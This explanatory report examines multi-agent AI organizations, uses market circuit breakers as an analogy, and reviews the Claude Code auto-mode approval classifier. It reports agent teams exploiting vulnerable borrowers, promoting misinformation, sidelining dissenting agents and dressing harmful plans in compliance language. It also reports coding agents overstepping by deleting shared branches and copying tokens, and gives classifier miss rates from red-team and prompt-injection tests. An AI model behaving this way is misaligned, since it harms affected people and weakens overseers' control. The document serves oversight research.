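An article with a risk of 0.9 lost 63% of its score, while one with a risk of 0.1 lost 7%. The 50 articles the agent selected drew 2.7 million views, and ten of them were misinformation.

The software team's documentation for the same task also gave minimizing misinformation as a goal, although it had loosened the limit from 5% to 20%. But the team's ranking code used the formula

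0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the articles with the highest scores first. As a result, 44 of its 50 articles were misinformation, and they drew 4.1 million views. One agent had written the documentation and another the ranking code, and neither saw the conflict.

This looks more like a mix-up than a decision to put views ahead of accuracy. The team's formula doesn't include views, and it would make sense in a tool that sends the most suspicious articles to fact-checkers. Views rose because the false articles were popular. Still, no reviewer caught the mistake, which should have been clear to anyone who compared the code with the original request.

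In a second run, the agent that wrote the evaluation script had received no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximized misinformation. It asked for approval from the agent responsible for the ranking engine, which approved the strategy without mentioning that its own algorithm was more balanced. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

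### Better business scores, worse adherence

With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations on average scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. One client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers included low-income households and minority communities who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to help the bank target them and proposed clearer fees and financial education instead. Its response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization proposed finding customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and sending refinancing offers to borrowers who seemed likely to repay early. Its response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

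Across the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, almost half of the scale's six-point range. They also refused more often, and refusals usually get nearly perfect ethics scores. When the researchers removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, so most of it came from what the proposals recommended.

The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a single agent or an organization had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, and give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organizations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The AI graders gave averages of 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were paid online workers, not specialists in ethics. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much raters would have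 disagreed.

The business scores for the consulting tasks should be treated with more caution. Under the grading instructions, proposals scored higher for addressing the client's actual problem rather than an easier or more ethical one, and for having the most aggressive timeline. An agent that declined to exploit borrowers therefore lost business points almost by definition. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new research papers, also calls the absolute numbers somewhat artificial, because the researchers built a temptation into every scenario.

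The sepsis task avoids the grading problem. Discharging a patient cost 1 unit, treating one cost 8, and a quarter of the patients had sepsis. A perfect program would therefore cost 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1, or 2.75 units per patient, and any program that cost less must have discharged some patients with sepsis. The organizations wrote most of the programs with the lowest cost per patient, and those programs also missed the most cases.

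### Models mattered more than organization charts

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. Anthropic had tested the newer model specifically for safety when it acts as an agent. The table shows the organizations' average score minus the single agents' average score.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
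|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | no significant change | +0.09 | no significant change |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two settings remained. In the auto plant and election tasks, a few organizations of Opus 4.5 agents still produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which is not visible in the averages.

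OpenAI's GPT models showed no such gap, but this isn't reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so its organizations did poor work.

Both Claude models date from 2025. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, reports that the problem shows no clear trend as models become more capable. Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

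To see whether a different structure would help, Shen and colleagues generated 90 versions of the consultancy. These had between 3 and 16 agents, different mixes of roles and different rules about who could email whom. Some were hierarchies, some sent everything through a central agent, and some had no levels. The researchers also varied the share of agents told to ignore ethics.

The structures made little difference, though hierarchies and organizations with a central agent scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents without the harmful instructions mattered more. A larger share raised ethics scores and lowered business scores. Adding even a few agents with those instructions to an otherwise well-behaved group reduced its ethics score without a comparable gain in business value.

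These results do not rule out organizational remedies. The researchers changed who could communicate, but they did not vary the power to block a proposal. A new email network may let an objection reach more colleagues, but it does not oblige any of them to act on it.

### Why colleagues did not act as checks

Part of the problem began when managers divided the work. An agent preparing financial projections for the bank could do its job well without asking which customers would pay the extra fees. Some agents with broader roles considered the whole request and raised concerns. In the software team, the project manager sometimes left a constraint out of a ticket, and the coder and reviewer then worked from the incomplete ticket.

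Agents that objected in the consultancy often lost their influence. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues describe agents that ignored emails from other agents with ethical concerns or left them out of later conversations. If an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and sent their contributions to those still working. The agent collecting these contributions then received fewer objections and was less likely to refuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* calls these records harder to dismiss than the scores.

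Dropping the agents that objected changed how many refusals it took to stop the work. Suppose a single agent would refuse a harmful request 60% of the time, and five agents each decide independently. If one refusal could stop the work, the organization would refuse about 99% of the time. If the other agents carry on without those that refuse, the work stops only when all five refuse, about 8% of the time. The organization would then do the harmful work about 92% of the time, compared with 40% for a single agent. Real agents' refusals would be correlated, which would make the difference smaller.

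In debates, dissenters usually gave way to the majority. Here, some agents kept objecting but could not affect the result. An agent in the consultancy could stop only its own contribution, unlike a sailor on an aircraft carrier, who can stop a landing alone.

Other agents accepted a harmful suggestion and added caveats. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness training, since agents tended to go along with one another's requests. In the bank proposal, the agents responded to concerns by adding a plan to document business reasons for the lending strategy, which would help the bank defend the harmful strategy against regulators. A person who saw only the finished proposal might take the compliance section as a sign that somebody had checked it.

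The software reviewers had more power because they could reject a colleague's work, but they rarely used it to protect the overall goal. This resembles how people relax when they expect someone else to check, though an agent may have considered only its own ticket.

Srinivasan and Matthews found that this diffusion of responsibility explained much of the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures in the whole system. When problems appeared, the agents were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as another agent's responsibility.

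### More review or a clear duty

Shen and colleagues report that simple remedies based on review did not close the gap. The software team already required agents to get peer approval and still produced harmful programs, which supports this finding.

Srinivasan and Matthews tested several remedies. Having agents criticize one another's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably bring teams back to the behavior of a single agent. Making a designated lead responsible for the safety of the whole system was effective, and so was having a coordinator publish safety specifications for the team.

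Both measures address the loss of constraints when a manager divides a job. In the news task, a published specification could have shown every coder the 5% limit, and a safety lead could have run the finished program and counted the false articles. General criticism doesn't make anyone responsible for that check. *AI Safety at the Frontier* had concluded from the first study that changing how agents work together could not solve the problem alone. The follow-up suggests that such changes can help considerably if they give one agent a clear duty or all agents the same written limits.

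### Giving at least k agents the power to prevent harm

A designer could also count the agents that could have prevented a harmful outcome. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study decisions that agents make one after another. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before that outcome, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm whatever the others did. A process has k-oversight if each harmful outcome it can reach has at least k responsible agents.

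Their first example has three lakes, A, B and C, and three factories that must each dump a load of pollution. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The factories choose in order, and each sees the earlier choices.

If factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses B, factory 3 can save all the fish by choosing C. If it chooses A instead, it is responsible. But if factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C, factory 3 will kill fish whatever it does. Factory 2 could have chosen B, but factory 3 might then still have chosen A, so factory 2 had no strategy that guaranteed safety. Factory 1 had none either, so nobody is responsible under this definition.

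Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company closes this gap, because the company can send its two loads to the two lakes that factory 1 doesn't use. Putting factories 1 and 2 under one company doesn't close it, because factory 3 could still ruin any plan. The result therefore depends on which decisions an agent controls as well as how many.

The second example has six factories, two for each pair of lakes, and it now takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent controls the first factory for each pair, and another controls the second. If the first agent puts one load in each lake, no lake gets more than three, because the other agent can add at most two to any lake. The second agent can guarantee safety in the same way. Fish can die only if both agents fail to use a safe strategy, so the process has two-oversight and would remain safe if one agent went rogue.

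Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too, and that a computer can find it efficiently. In the proof, they assign each situation a number, roughly how many avoidable wrong moves separate it from harm. A move can lower the number by at most one, and whoever is moving can always choose a move that does not lower it. The designer gives one agent every decision made at number 1, another every decision made at number 2, and so on up to k. If the process starts at k or higher, it cannot reach harm unless each of the k agents makes an avoidable wrong move.

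Adding agents therefore cannot create more oversight than the process allows. In the three-factory example, a single wrong move can make harm unavoidable, so no division of control gives two-oversight. That would require a process with more room to recover, such as one where each lake can absorb three loads.

Under this definition, responsibility also depends on the voting rule. Suppose three reviewers vote in turn on a harmful action and the majority decides. If the first two approve it, no reviewer is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a rejection alone. If approval must be unanimous, each reviewer could have stopped the action, so all three are responsible. Most people would blame all three in both cases. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge this about a similar vote, in which three agents decide to kill a cat. Their definition is therefore narrower than the everyday idea of responsibility.

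The definition identifies a weakness in the consultancy. The communication director could always have refused to write a harmful proposal, but a specialist could not prevent one if its colleagues could work around it. The software team looks better under the definition. A coder could have written a safer ranking formula, and if a rejection was final, the reviewer could have blocked the harmful one. That piece of work would then have had two-oversight, but the reviewer approved the harmful formula.

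Formal responsibility alone would probably not have changed that reviewer's behavior. The definition counts what an agent could have done, whether or not it looks for a problem or thinks looking is its job. It also assumes that each agent knows the current state of the process, but the coders saw only parts of the project. The safety lead's success suggests giving an agent both the duty to check the whole result and the information to do so. If the consultancy gave such a lead a veto over the final proposal, the lead and the communication director could each stop a harmful one, and the other agents could not bypass the lead by leaving it off an email.

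## Trading halts: what a forced delay does to fast machines

A group of AI agents may finish its work before a safety lead with a veto has had time to review it. Exchanges have faced this problem with automated traders for decades, and they deal with it by halting trading for anywhere from a few seconds to the rest of the day. They also record orders and trades to a fraction of a second, so trading halts are a well-documented case of people slowing machines on purpose.

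### The crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, when worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the official report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many, partly by hand.

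Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, probably bought the first contracts and then began selling them to one another. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so that the program, which sells 9% of volume, sells 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 without any new buyers. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in those 14 seconds, and standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

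At 2:45:28 CME's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010), the system pauses automatically if stop orders, which sell once the price falls to a chosen level, would push the price beyond a set range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to climb.

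CME also capped any single E-mini order at 2,000 contracts. The cap gave no protection here because the program fed its contracts into the market gradually. A limit on the size of each action can fail to prevent a series of small actions that together cause harm.

### What five seconds could do

Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but at their recent rate the high-frequency traders would have traded about 9,000 more contracts in that time. The pause interrupted the loop because, without trades, there was no volume for the selling program to follow and no lower price to set off more stop orders. Meanwhile, buyers could add orders. In remarks in 2010, the CFTC described this as the purpose of the pause.

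The seller's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising. The recovery therefore depended on buyers coming back. This is only one event, and nobody knows how the price would have moved without the pause.

A delay can let a system settle even if it is too short for a person to decide anything. For that, the delay has to be much longer than the machines' reaction time, and something outside the machines' feedback loop has to push the system back toward normal, as bargain hunters do in a market. A delay meant for human decisions has to be long enough for a person with attention to spare to understand the case.

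Trading firms' own pauses went badly that afternoon. As the E-mini fell, many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could work out whether the prices were errors, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market, which stayed open without them. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges canceled these trades after the close.

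Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Something similar happened between exchanges. According to CME Group, which had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders went to other exchanges, where the share price fell to one cent at 2:47:54. Regulators responded in June 2010 with a rule that if a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, all US markets had to stop trading the stock for five minutes.

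### Market-wide halts and March 2020

The United States also has halts that stop trading in all stocks. Exchanges created them after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in a day. These halts are meant to give people time to decide. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020) quotes their stated purpose, which included "enhanced opportunity to assess information".

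Under the current rules, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. Newsquawk's *US equity market circuit breakers* (2025) shows the same percentages for CME's index futures in April 2025.

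The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges arrived at these numbers after several attempts. The first rule, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 or 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. By October 1997, even after the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, a fall of only 4.54% was enough to stop trading. The exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. They lowered these after the 2010 crash, which stopped at about 9%, just short of the 10% needed for a halt.

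The current rules stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Stock exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities as planned. CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

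The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the March 2020 halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Prices swung less after trading reopened, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group consisted of exchanges and a financial industry regulator, advised by trading and investment firms. It had no comparable days without halts, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, when trading is often rough and might have calmed down anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". In 2010 prices had fallen because buyers briefly disappeared, and a pause could bring them back. In March 2020 prices fell because companies were worth less, so a pause could at most give investors time to estimate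 their new value.

### China's halts and the rush to sell

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both thresholds on January 4, the rule's first trading day, and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize prices, delayed their adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility.

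One explanation is the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt pulls prices toward the threshold. An investor who may need cash this afternoon can wait to sell if the market is expected to stay open. If trading might halt in ten minutes, waiting is risky, so the investor sells now. Others reason the same way, and their combined sales push the price to the threshold and trigger the halt.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a halt rule. In the model, trading surges and volatility rises sharply as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings while the market was collapsing. By one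 measure, the pull toward the ceiling became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the threshold for a halt.

The evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. The WFE, the exchanges' global trade association, examined detailed trade and quote records and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also saw no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because the index kept falling after the halts at 7%. That continued fall is weak evidence, since the question is whether traders rushed to sell before the index reached 7%. The trading on March 11 is more relevant, because the index fell 6.07% and then turned back before reaching 7%.

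The gap between thresholds could explain much of the difference. China's second threshold was only two percentage points below the first and shut the market for the day, so investors had reason to sell in the minutes between the halts. The US thresholds are now six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. In 1997, the US thresholds were also close together and the second halt also ended the day, which many observers thought had added to the selling after the first halt. But the two countries' markets also differ in other ways, including the large share of individual investors in China.

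Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses*, found that the mere existence of the US rule for pausing trading in single stocks changed traders' behavior, which they regard as a safeguard. A less predictable trigger may reduce the rush to sell before a halt, known as the magnet effect. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this effect is weaker when the halt depends on volatility than when it depends on a price level.

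### Removing the reward for being first

Exchanges can halt trading when a race between fast machines goes wrong, but they can also change their rules to make speed less valuable. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines gaps between the price of the E-mini futures contract and that of a fund that tracks the same index. The first firm to trade on such a gap can profit with little risk. Firms spent heavily on faster connections, and the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

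The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fiber that delays them by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. The delay is the same for every trader, so an order that arrives 10 microseconds before another is still 10 microseconds ahead when it leaves the coil. The coil works because IEX does not delay its own updates to orders whose price follows the wider market. When prices change elsewhere, IEX can update these orders before a fast trader's delayed order arrives to exploit the old price.

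Budish and his coauthors proposed a stronger measure, which would replace continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would treat all orders that arrive within an interval as simultaneous and trade them at one price. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $101, and ten firms see that someone is still offering it for $100. In continuous trading, the fastest firm gets the dollar. In an auction, the ten firms have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward $101, and the seller may have time to withdraw the offer. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond interval, which happens about one time in a thousand.

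The same rule could help where agents compete. If several companies' agents bid for a delivery contract and the first acceptable bid wins, an agent that checks its figures loses to one that doesn't. If the buyer instead opens all bids at noon, the agents can spend the morning checking. This works only if everyone accepts the same deadline. AI developers who wanted to slow down together would face the same problem.

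### Circuit breakers for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes halts for economies in which many agents trade with one another. The triggers would include a rapid rise in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The response would start with higher fees or limits on the fastest agents and could extend to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the problem had been classified and, if necessary, contained. Reid and colleagues suggest a required wait between an agent's decision and its action in a market, and pauses when the actions of many agents become too closely correlated. Neither proposal includes numerical thresholds or a test.

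Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, ran tests in a simulated market for one share worth $100. They first asked three language models what they would do in various situations, and all three usually chose to sell their whole position after a false report of an investigation. They then simulated hundreds of small investors whose agents made decisions in the same way, once every four minutes. The table shows the average deepest price fall within an hour when 400 agents imitate DeepSeek, one of the three models.

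| Controls | False headline | Large sale | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit for each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute, and no language model is involved in triggering it. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Stopping the agent works better than making it sell. When the researchers had the agents sell at a 3% loss instead, each wave of sales set off the next, and the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs.

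In 300 runs with the false headline, the pause that US exchanges now use for single large stocks never started. It starts when the price stays 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Exchanges had designed the pause for faster traders. A five-second pause like the one in 2010 would not have helped either, because it would have fitted between two of the agents' decisions.

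The freeze also stopped harmless trading. In an hour without any shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The simulation also favors the freeze, because it includes traders who always know the true value and keep buying while the agents wait. The simulated agents could not learn, but *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) warns that real ones might learn to trade just short of a trigger or to profit from what predictably follows a halt. Few builders seem to be preparing even a simple halt. Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published designs for trading agents describes one that is independent of the language model.

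### Where the comparison with an agent organization fails

Most agent organizations have no equivalent of the buyers who returned in 2010. If a company pauses a team of coding agents for five seconds or an hour, nothing outside the team corrects their plan, and they resume where they stopped. A settling delay can still help with a runaway exchange of messages or a queue of repeated requests, but not with a misunderstood instruction, such as the ranking formula that favored false articles.

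Exchanges also know what to measure. A 7% fall in price is a clear signal, even when nobody knows the cause. An agent organization can count messages, deletions and payments, but agents may do harmful work at a normal rate. A fixed limit on those counts would also go out of date as the company added agents, as the Dow thresholds did when share prices rose.

Trading is simpler to halt than the work of AI agents. Every order passes through an exchange, an unfilled order does no damage, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades of May 6, 2010, that evening. Agents may have several routes to the same database, so a halt on one tool can send them to another, much as orders for Accenture moved to exchanges that were still open. A halt may also leave a task half done or come after an agent has done something nobody can reverse.

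Agents also need a different rule for ending a halt. A market can reopen after 15 minutes because thousands of people with their own money at stake have had time to reconsider. Agents that restart on a timer would resume even if no one had investigated. If a person must approve the restart, a false alarm at night could stop the whole organization until morning, which would tempt the company to make the trigger less sensitive or approve restarts automatically.

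## Approval prompts in Claude Code

A company that requires a person to approve every restart will be tempted to approve restarts automatically. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, faced a similar temptation many times a day because the program asked permission before almost everything it did. During 2026, Anthropic began using an automatic check for most of these decisions. It also published figures on how users had answered the requests.

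### From a person to a classifier

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to stop and ask for approval before each file change and command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of a replacement, described this default as safe but acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

The prompts guarded against real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. But users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic reported that over time people stopped looking closely at what they approved.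 This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, happens when people are asked to approve many mostly harmless actions.

Users who tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, or switch the prompts off altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%. But a sandbox takes work to set up and interferes with tasks that need network access. Switching the prompts off requires no setup, but it gives no protection.

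Auto mode is meant to lie between these two. Reading files, searching them, and making edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later, need no approval. A second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions, including most commands. It first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick step alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

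The second step also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the full check missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the quick step alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

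When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user. A false rejection therefore usually leads to one retry without interrupting the user.

Auto mode began in March as a preview for Team plan customers. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. It still recommends approval prompts for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

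### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of prompts for single actions. But they rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting.

Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. As of June, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, even perfect reviewers in the remaining sessions could have stopped only 75% of them. The actual loss of protection was probably smaller, because some users bypass prompts inside isolated environments, where Anthropic considers it acceptable.

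To measure how carefully people read prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to calculate how often both or neither did.

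| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, keeping both checks would have added almost nothing to the classifier's protection, raising the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognize, though people and language models may fail for different reasons in general.

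Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Turan had to assume a decline of this kind when simulating a tired reviewer, and Anthropic has now measured one. Some of the difference may be due to who was still being tested, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the beginning.

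Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from customers who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program).

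### How far the evidence supports the change

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and more autonomous agents make that product more useful. This is a reason to look for gaps in the data, but not to dismiss it. Anthropic also published results that count against auto mode, including its 17% miss rate on real oversteps.

High approval rates are weak evidence that reviewers are careless. If one command in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The test with planted commands is much stronger evidence, because all of those commands deserved a refusal.

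However, the testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose and nobody to answer to if they approved a mistake. A developer whose own database is at risk may read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody has repeated the test with developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6% figure could be much too high or much too low.

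Testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. Even if an agent ran longer and attempted more in auto mode, it would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. The classifier could lose this advantage when compared with a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression."

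The comparison of real sessions is weaker because it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not report how often it flags each kind. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, for example, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto sessions, so manual approval would be slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or been more skilled.

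The same self-selection affects the 25% rise in pull requests. Customers who adopt a new mode early may already have been the most productive. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure whether the changes were good or whether the people responsible understood them.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could turn the agent against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against the latest Claude models even with no checks, so most of that protection came from the models themselves.

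None of these measurements shows whether people still understand the work. A developer who approves commands one at a time at least sees some of what the agent is doing, while one who returns after several hours sees a finished change. Reading everything agents produce isn't realistic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

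Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. An 11% miss rate would do the most harm in these cases. But a user who has rarely needed to check anything may be out of practice when such a change comes up.

### Studies by outside researchers

Developers describe much the same behavior in surveys. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. About a third of those who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Still, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention was at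 least partly selective.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review cannot make up for this, even when a company requires a second engineer to do it, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but knowing of incidents was evidently not enough to make these developers careful.

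The prompts are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. A prompt typically shows a command rather than its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user cannot tell from the prompt what the script will do.

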